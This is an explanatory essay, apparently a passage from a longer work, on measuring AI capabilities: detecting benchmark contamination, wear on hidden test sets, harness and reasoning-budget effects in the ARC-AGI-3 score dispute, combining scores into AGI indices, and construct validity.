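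Developers can do this on a much larger scale. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles in the style of a test, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practiced something similar to most of the hidden ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. Those are ARC's standard colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. This shows that the model knew the format, which is public, but not that it had seen any hidden puzzle.

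### Looking for leaked tasks

Contamination often happens by accident. Developers collect training text from all over the internet, and that text includes published tests and discussions of them.

A developer can search its own training data for test tasks. *AssetForge* (2026) describes a check of two training files, with 6,000 records each, against 600 public test tasks. The check looked first for exact copies, then for near copies, measured by how many five-word sequences two texts shared. To catch rewordings, software turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. Unrelated texts scored up to 0.9166 and deliberately reworded copies scored 0.9374, so the cutoff was the midpoint, 0.9270. The closest match between a training record and a test task scored 0.9089, and the check flagged nothing.

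The cutoff is only as reliable as the rewordings used to set it, and some leaks aren't rewordings. For example, solving the training problem 47 × 86 + 10 also gives the answer to the test question 47 × 86. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two models from the chipmaker Nvidia, covers this case. A language model compared training problems with test questions and sorted the pairs into types, including direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers, leaked methods and pairs that were similar only in style. The last two types are closer to practicing a format than to memorizing.

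Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for traces of it in the model's behavior. One method is the *canary string*, a long random code that test-makers put in every file of a test. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, included one with a request that developers filter out any file containing it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text that included it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says that parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into the training data, so the company left the test out of its results. A model's failure to complete the code proves little, however, because people who copy a question into a forum post don't copy the code.

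*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates how much of each test had leaked into four Chinese base models, which are models that haven't yet had their final rounds of training. These are some of the results, as a percentage of each test's questions:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
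| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The leaked share of GSM8K ranges from under 1 percent to 80 percent depending on the model, so it makes little sense to call the test "contaminated" without naming one. The WinoGrande result in the bottom row may be a false alarm. WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a sentence can appear to have leaked when the model has only produced something close to the other sentence in the pair.

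Leaked answers inflate scores most at the hard levels of a battery, where the model could solve few of the questions without them. At the easy levels, even a large leak may have little effect. Suppose 80 percent of a test's answers have leaked, at random, and the model remembers all of them. If it could have solved 95 percent of the questions anyway, the leak adds only about 4 points. If it could have solved 30 percent, the leak adds 56 points and the score becomes 86.

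### GSM1k and other parallel tests

The most direct way to measure this damage is to write a new test that matches the old one. In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems. By 2024 it was one of the most widely used tests of language models, and many people suspected that models had memorized parts of it. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps and the share of people who could solve the problems, then gave both sets to dozens of models.

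Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and in several families nearly every model did worse, whatever its size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But the leading models of the time showed hardly any gap, and every model, including those with inflated GSM8K scores, could solve many problems it had never seen.

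Later that year, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried a less laborious method in *GSM-Symbolic*, turning GSM8K problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one version to the next and fell when the numbers changed. The method catches a model that has memorized an answer, but it can miss one that has memorized the steps, because the steps stay the same.

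### Reading a gap between public and hidden scores

A test-maker who publishes some tasks and hides the rest can look for the same kind of gap. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* says the exam has a private set of questions for periodically measuring how much models have overfitted to the public ones.

Suppose a system gets 92 of 100 public tasks right and 340 of 400 hidden ones, or 85 percent. The gap is 7 points. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in both scores:

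√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The true gap is probably between 0.6 and 13.4 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either way. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be trivial or very large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small public set, so adding more hidden tasks would hardly reduce it.

The public tasks may also be easier. To check, the team can give both sets to people who have seen neither. If they average 95 percent on the public tasks and 91 percent on the hidden ones, the difference in difficulty probably explains about 4 of the 7 points. The remaining 3 are well within the margin of error. On ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the public games easier, so a gap alone is not evidence of contamination.

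*Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests how systems build up skills over many tasks, matches its public and private sets by AI success rates. It started with 90 candidate rules and removed them one at a time until the success rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on the remaining 50 were as close as possible to their rates on 50 public ARC tasks. This method has a serious drawback. If the models did well on the public tasks partly because they had practiced them, matching would produce a private set that is too easy and remove the gap in scores that should reveal the practice. Matching on human results avoids this problem.

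Matching scores on the known and held-back tests don't prove a clean result either, since practice on thousands of similar tasks or a leak of the held-back set can raise both scores equally.

### How a hidden test wears out

Every reported score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. In the extreme case, a team answers 100 true-or-false questions without seeing them and learns only its total score. It then changes one answer at a time and resubmits. The total rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. After 101 submissions, the team knows every answer.

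That trick is impractical when each answer is a whole colored grid, but luck causes a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 teams enter equally good programs, each with a 40 percent chance of solving any of 100 tasks. Their scores would average 40, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9 tasks. The best of 1,000 scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the winner would solve about 56 tasks with a program no better than the rest. Copying its methods would not make the other programs any better.

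*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the first ARC test had used the same 100 hidden tasks since 2019, and that four competitions had returned about 10,000 scores on them. In 2025, according to ARC Prize, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions. The foundation responded by using one hidden set for the scores teams see during a competition and another for the final result. In the example above, the lucky winner would drop back to about 40 on the second set.

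Studies of test reuse have found less damage than this arithmetic suggests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions in which teams submitted repeatedly against one hidden set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Scores on the two sets mostly agreed. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues made new versions of two heavily used image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the first and 11 to 14 on the second, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old tests corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. If the improvements had come from years of tuning to the old tests, they should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy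 probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

The results are mild partly because competing programs tend to make the same mistakes, so the top score owes less to luck than it would among 1,000 independent programs. But these studies are about people who tuned their programs using scores, so they offer little reassurance about a language model that was trained on the questions and answers.

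Keeping a test secret also doesn't make up for weak tasks. In the 2020 ARC competition, the best program solved only about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, but all the teams' programs together solved 49 percent, every one of them using some form of brute-force search. Nobody had leaked the puzzles, but many could be solved by a method that the test wasn't meant to reward.

### A harness built on three games

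The Duke University harness let Claude Opus 4.6 run code to search its record of past moves. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on one ARC-AGI-3 game (a variant of TR87) but stayed at 0 on another (BP35). Before the launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three games, and it then tested the harnesses on the full public set.

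The Decoder describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

The two scores don't quite establish that. By the paper's own account, the researchers built their harnesses on games called LS20, FT09 and VC33. TR87 isn't one of them, so it seems to have been new to the builders as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists an agent from the same four Duke researchers at 50.2 percent across all 25 public games. Even if it scored 100 percent on the three practice games, it must have averaged about 43 percent on the other 22:

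(25 × 50.2 − 3 × 100) / 22 ≈ 43.4

The teams on that leaderboard report their own scores, and the listed agent may differ from the version that the foundation tested. Still, it is more likely that the harness helped a great deal with some new games and not at all with others. It would have looked like a general solution to someone who tested it only on TR87 and useless to someone who tested it only on BP35, which is a good reason to judge a harness on dozens of hidden games.

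The example supports the foundation's decision to keep public-set scores off its official leaderboard. Builders can study the public games for as long as they like, and by the end of July three agents on the community leaderboard had scored at least 99 percent. The foundation also released a program that scores 100 percent by replaying human moves.

### Opus 5 on Witness

With Opus 5, the question is whether training, as opposed to added software, had prepared the model for one type of game. Witness uses the same way of scoring moves as ARC-AGI-3, and its main score covers the first five levels of each private game. The paper that Ning and colleagues published in September gives Opus 5 a lower score than the 43.4 that Ning had reported in July, but it also shows how much the comparison depends on the harness:

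| Test and harness | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 1.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Witness, board laid out in text | 22.8 | 30.6 | 7.8 |
| Witness, board as a raw grid | 11.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
| Witness, minimal harness similar to ARC-AGI-3's | 3.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 |

The gain on Witness is about a quarter of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 when the board is laid out in text, and about two-thirds when the model is given the raw grid. Opus 4.8 lost half its score when it had to read the raw grid, while Opus 5 lost almost nothing, so much of the improvement may be in reading grids.

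Training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would produce that improvement, since those games also present the board as a 64-by-64 grid and run on the same software as Witness. But so would a general improvement in reading structured data, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

The gains are also uncertain. Each Witness score is an average over five runs, and the variation between runs gives the 7.8-point gain a margin of about 5 points either way. That margin covers only repeated play of the same 17 games, and a different set of games could shift the result further.

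According to The Decoder, Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, also objected that the Witness game Opus 5 quickly succeeded on has common mechanics and so doesn't test novelty, and that the model's poor result on one unusual game might be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

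A model need not gain equally on two tests of different difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, twice as much as Opus 5, but 27.6 on Witness, slightly less than Opus 5. Over all twenty levels of each Witness game, however, Astra leads by 11.3 to 9.4. Perhaps both companies trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, or perhaps the two tests require different skills.

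The Witness comparison shows that a 20-fold increase on one test shouldn't be read as a 20-fold increase in the ability to learn rules, though it can't prove that Anthropic trained on similar games, let alone on the hidden ones. Anthropic could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with such games and one without, and testing both on Witness.

### Keeping a hidden test useful

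The simplest design is to publish a sample and hide the rest. Kelly and colleagues released about 20 percent of Humanity's First Exam, about 109 of its 544 prompts, with the same mix of categories as the whole. Because the two parts are alike, a gap between a model's scores on them is easier to interpret than one on ARC-AGI-3. But if the public part has 27 families of prompts and the hidden part has 109 families, the gap in a leading model's strict score has a margin of error of about 11 points, so only severe overfitting would be detectable.

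Because the public sample resembles the hidden tasks, it also helps anyone who wants to generate practice tasks. For that reason, the ARC foundation made its hidden games deliberately unlike the public ones. A test-maker has to decide which risk matters more. A matched sample is better for reading and arithmetic, where practice on similar tasks mostly teaches the skill itself, but a test of learning new rules should use different hidden tasks, because such practice defeats its purpose.

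A task generator with secret seeds can make a fresh test for each system with almost no extra work. This prevents systems from memorizing answers, but a developer who has the generator can still train on millions of its tasks. That hardly matters for addition, but for rule-learning the generator has to produce new rules, not just new examples of old ones, and someone has to check that the rules work. In Witness, two independently written programs have to agree on which paths a new rule allows, and a language model that didn't create the game has to work out the rule by playing. These checks and others rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules and 97 percent of candidate levels.

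Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. Google DeepMind wrote Humanity's First Exam and has its own models on the leaderboard. The top score went to an OpenAI model, so there is no sign of favoritism, but rivals would have more reason to trust an outside custodian of the hidden tasks. That custodian would also need funding that is independent of the companies whose models are tested. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. The month before, OpenAI had announced a record score on the test for its o3 model.

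A custodian also needs a safe way to run the test. In *Continual-ARC*, as in the ARC competitions, entrants hand over their code and the tasks never leave the custodian's computers. Companies won't hand over their best models, so to test them a custodian has to send the tasks to the company's servers, where someone could keep a copy. The ARC foundation accepts this risk for one set of 55 games, which it calls semi-private, and keeps another 55 for the competition. If the same system's scores rose much faster on the first set than on the second, that would suggest a leak.

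Testers eventually need to replace hidden tasks. A team with 400 sign photos could publish 80, use 220 for routine tests during the year, and save 100 for a single final test. At the end of the year, it would publish the 220, move the final 100 into routine use, and take new photos for the next final test. Results on the published photos could no longer support a claim about how well a system reads new signs, but the photos would still make a good baseline test.

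## Running the tests and reading changes over time

A team gives the same 200 hidden tasks to one model in March and to its successor in September, and the score rises from 160 to 170. Before concluding that the new model is better, the team has to rule out luck and check that nothing else about the test changed.

### Keeping the conditions the same

Luck is the easier problem to deal with, because both models did the same tasks and the team only needs to count the results that changed. If the September model got 14 tasks right that the March model missed, and missed 4 that the March model got right, the net gain is 10 tasks. Its standard error is about √(14 + 4), or 4.2 tasks, so the true gain is probably between 2 and 18. If the September model had done 200 different tasks of equal difficulty, the standard error would have been 7.6 tasks and the range would have been −5 to 25. The four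 lost tasks are also worth checking, since some users may depend on them.

To address the other problem, the team should record for each test date the exact model version, the harness (the software around the model), the tools the model could use, its reasoning budget and the number of attempts.

The test record should identify the exact model version, because one product name can cover several. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the final model and a "railfree" one, apparently with some restrictions removed. The record should also include scoring decisions, since METR warns that the model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR detected and handled certain results.

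The reasoning budget can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

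In the Standard harness, raising the reasoning setting from medium to max adds 24 points to Astra's score. A team that used medium in March and max in September would see a large improvement even if the model hadn't changed. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves, the differences between settings are small and show no consistent trend, so they may be due to chance.

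ARC Prize's testing policy is to report a single run without averaging, leave tools off by default, and never enable web search, which could leak hidden tasks. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 a run, but all eight runs in the table exceeded that cap. A team should therefore publish the settings of each run as well as its general rules.

### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. But it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to the official harness.

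That harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages, and Sol lost track of what it had done.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

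Many readers saw a different comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets the 38.3 percent beside Sol's official 7.8 and Claude Opus 5's 30.2. Both official scores come from the hidden games, while the 38.3 comes from the public ones. The two settings account only for the rise from 13.3 to 38.3, about a factor of three. There is no reliable way to convert a public score into a hidden one. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its policy but easier in its paper on the test, and Sol did better on them.

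So OpenAI showed that the harness had limited Sol's performance, but not that Sol was better than Opus 5. Showing that would require testing both models on the same games, with each model's reasoning kept. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the official comparison was unfair to OpenAI as well.

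ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardized setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then said that a harness is off limits if it was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but that general settings are acceptable if a company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of score.

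The official score measured how well a model plays when it can carry forward only what it writes down, while OpenAI's score measured how well it plays under the conditions OpenAI's customers get. Discarding a model's earlier reasoning is as much a design choice as keeping it, and OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning available, which weakens The Decoder's description of the official test as one of pure model performance.

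OpenAI's setup is more informative for someone choosing a product, but the Standard harness has an advantage for comparing scores from different dates, because it can stay fixed for years. A provider may improve its compaction between tests, which would raise the score without any change in the model. Testers can't correct for a harness by adding a constant, because its effect varies. Keeping the reasoning raised Sol's score by 25 points on the public games and Astra's by about 37 on the hidden ones.

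A harness can raise scores much more than OpenAI's did. In August, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the 25 public games with a perfect score. Bedi's agents learn from one another, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The manuals meant that the games were no longer unfamiliar to Gemini, so its score does not measure how well it handles a new game.

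Even the human figure depends on who calculates it. Bedi gives a human baseline of 95.4, while OpenAI estimates from the official play logs that the average tester scored 48. Sol's score of 38.3 is far below Bedi's baseline but within 10 points of OpenAI's estimate.

### Combining scores

A battery produces many scores, but most readers want a single one. The best-known attempt to supply it is *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten abilities are worth up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

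| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage means learning from new experience, such as recalling next week what a user said today. The project's website still lists only these two models, so the much stronger models of 2026 have no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the 33, estimated a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary research to close most of the gaps, but thought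 memory storage would need a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but the scores still depend on how the list divides up the mind. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory. If they were counted as one ability, scored as the average of the three, GPT-5 would get 65 instead of 57 and GPT-4 would get 29. Leaving out speed, as Google DeepMind's framework does, would give 60 and 27. GPT-5 scores a little over twice as much as GPT-4 in every version, so the finding of rapid progress is more reliable than the claim that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to some goal.

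A bigger problem is that a total lets strengths cancel out weaknesses. In this invented example, two systems have the same average:

| | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 100 | 80 |
| Arithmetic | 95 | 75 |
| Reasoning | 85 | 70 |
| Vision | 80 | 70 |
| Memory | 0 | 65 |
| Average | 72 | 72 |
| Minimum | 0 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 71.8 |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, so a single zero makes it zero. C would be the better choice for answering separate questions but useless as an assistant that has to remember a client from week to week.

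Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this criticism of the AGI score. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a weak one holds back the rest, and he proposes a family of averages that differ in how harshly they treat unevenness:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s's are the n scores. When p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. Fourati's measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent.

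The criticism is sound, but the new scores are unreliable. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, yet Fourati reports 16 percent because he replaces zeros with a floor of about a millionth of the full score. With a floor of 1 percent, the geometric mean would be about 39 percent. The choice of floor thus affects the result more than most of GPT-5's abilities do. Fourati defends his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, which is 10 to 18 percent. His measure gives 24 percent, which is closer to that score than the 58 percent he reports for the ordinary average. But there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to agree, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 within a year.

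Real data would have the same problem near zero. If C's true success rate on memory tasks were 1 percent, it would fail every task in a set of 100 about 37 percent of the time, and its geometric mean would then be 0. If it got one task right, its geometric mean would be 36.

The minimum is also flawed, because chance tends to make it too low. A system with a true score of 70 percent in each of ten abilities, tested on 20 tasks for each, will typically have a lowest score of about 54 percent, even though it is no weaker in that ability than in the others.

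Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. In their example, an AI with a score of 90 and no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They rightly recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. A team that must add one more number should name the weakest ability and give its score with a margin of error.

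### When to add or retire a level

A level can saturate under one set of conditions and not another, as ARC-AGI-3 has with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness. Test-makers can often get more use from an easy level by tightening the rules, for example by giving credit only when every repeated attempt is right (pass^k). The stricter score measures something slightly different. In the Standard harness, models' scores differ partly because some models take better notes than others.

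The team should add a harder level while the best systems still fail a fair share of the current hardest one, perhaps when they reach 80 percent. Both levels will then give useful scores for a while, which the team needs to connect them. If the team waits until every system scores 99 percent, the old level won't show how far apart the systems are.

A level should stop counting in the ranking once the gaps between leading systems are no larger than the error in measuring them. On 200 tasks, the difference between 97 and 98.5 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, as large as the difference. Mistakes in the answer key also limit how high a flawless system can score. If 2 percent of the official answers are wrong, it scores 98 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent has matched the mistakes, which suggests that it learned the key. A level dropped from the ranking can still serve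 as a baseline test.

Some tests have no maximum score. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, overhauled its index and replaced some popular tests. One of the replacements, as VentureBeat describes it, has a judge compare two models' work without knowing which model did which, and turns the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. GPT-5.2 led with 1442, against 1259 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 183 points means winning about 74 percent of comparisons:

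1 / (1 + 10^(−183/400)) ≈ 0.74

Such ratings can keep rising, but they show only how models perform against each other. If every model in the pool improved equally, the ratings would not change. Artificial Analysis freezes each rating at the time of the evaluation to keep its index stable.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

Once a team changes the levels, a score of 60 on the old battery and a score of 35 on the new one could represent the same ability. The scores can be compared only through something that appears in both batteries.

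One option is to keep some old tasks in the new test. Item response theory gives every task a difficulty, but the zero point of the scale can differ between analyses. If twenty shared tasks have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old scale and −0.8 on the new one, the team adds 2 to every new score. A system with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale then has an ability of 2.5 on the old one.

The team should also check each shared task. A task with an old difficulty of 1.5 should come out near −0.5. If it comes out at −1.7, it has become much easier relative to the others, perhaps because its answer leaked, and the team should leave it out of the link.

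The other option is to run the same models on both batteries. This works even if all the old tasks have leaked since those models were trained, but the models must still be available. Companies withdraw old versions, so it helps to keep a few open models on the team's own computers, where nobody else can update them.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links scales in this way across the whole field. It uses a form of item response theory that treats a whole test roughly like a single task, so models that took different tests can share one scale if the tests overlap enough. Such a scale needs two fixed points, one to set its position and another to set the size of a unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error, so they appear to be the fixed points.

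| Model | Released | Index | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. No single test could have measured this, because a test hard enough for Fable 5 would have been far too hard for GPT-4.

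The index has a long reach but loses detail. Sol and Opus 5 are half a point apart, well within the error, yet Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. On a single scale, a gap like that counts as noise around a general ability. The table also has no row for people, so 162 can't be read as a distance above or below human level. Because the analysis estimates all the scores together, adding new tests can shift old results, so anyone quoting the index should give the date.

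### What a passed level permits one to say

When a system passes level 1 of the invented battery, the team can accurately report something like this: "On September 12, this version of the model, with code turned off and one attempt per task, read 19 of 20 printed signs correctly. At least 90 percent of the adults we tested scored that high."

Each shorter version adds a claim. "It reads signs as reliably as adults" is too strong, because 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from 75 to nearly 100 percent. "It can read street signs" depends on the twenty photos being similar to the signs found on streets. "It has human-level perception" depends on sign reading being a good measure of perception in general.

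That last assumption concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A reading test has poor construct validity, however precise its scores, if a system can pass it by recognizing loaves in a bakery window instead of reading.

A test can also be valid for people and not for machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, people complete patterns of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when the problems were pictures. When the models got the same problems as text, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. Enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic also caused a large drop in models' scores, though people would hardly notice the difference. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models mainly had trouble with seeing, not reasoning. The text versions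 probably exaggerate this a little, since a description also identifies which features of a picture matter. Still, someone who took the picture score as a measure of reasoning would have had developers work on reasoning instead of vision.

### Does a task measure the same ability in people and machines?

Psychologists call the property that Raven's test lacks here *measurement invariance*. A task has it if a person and a machine with equal ability have an equal chance of getting the task right:

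P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

A person and a machine of equal ability should be equally likely to get a given score. If they aren't, equal scores don't mean equal ability, and a human reference score is a poor standard for judging a machine.

A team can partly check whether a task works differently for people and models. In a level with 20 analogies, it can compare people and models that got about 15 of the first 19 right. If 80 percent of the people but only 35 percent of the models solve the last one, which uses a shuffled alphabet, that task works differently in the two groups. But the check compares each task with the others, so if shuffled alphabets made all 20 harder for models by the same amount, no task would stand out and the models would just look less able.

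Critics of using human tests for AI, including Ernest Davis, say this problem extends beyond a few bad tasks, because a machine can pass a test without the related skills that people who pass it usually have.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of past conversations, or search the web for facts that it can't recall accurately. It may pass a memory test but fail on a project that lasts weeks, once the record has grown too long.

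It is hard to decide what counts as a contortion. Compaction, one of the two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, makes up for limited memory by writing summaries, as people do with notebooks. GPT-5 took the AGI tests in a mode that can write out its reasoning before answering. This arguably uses skill at writing to make up for weakness at thinking silently, yet nobody deducted points for it. It seems better to let a system use whatever it will have in practice, and to make the test long enough that a bad substitute for a missing ability will fail.

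The paper responds to the wider criticism by relying on varied tasks. It specifies what a system must be able to do instead of tying the score to one fixed set of questions, and recommends rewording questions and trying similar new ones. It treats success on any particular dataset as necessary for an ability but usually not sufficient. This approach makes a narrow trick less likely to work, but a person has to judge the results, and two graders could score the same model differently.

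To show that a score matters outside the test, testers have to compare it with performance on real work. Varied tasks can't show this, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their own scores don't directly predict automation. GDPval, a test made by OpenAI, uses well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 did as well as or better than leading professionals on 70.9 percent of them. One such result can't validate a battery, because a generally strong model will do well on both the battery and GDPval.

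A sharper check would compare pairs of models with the same overall score but different memory scores. If the memory test measures memory, the model with the higher memory score should do better on jobs that last for weeks, where it has to recall earlier decisions, and no better on jobs that take ten minutes. If its advantage is just as large on the short jobs, or appears only there, the test measures something else and needs a different name.
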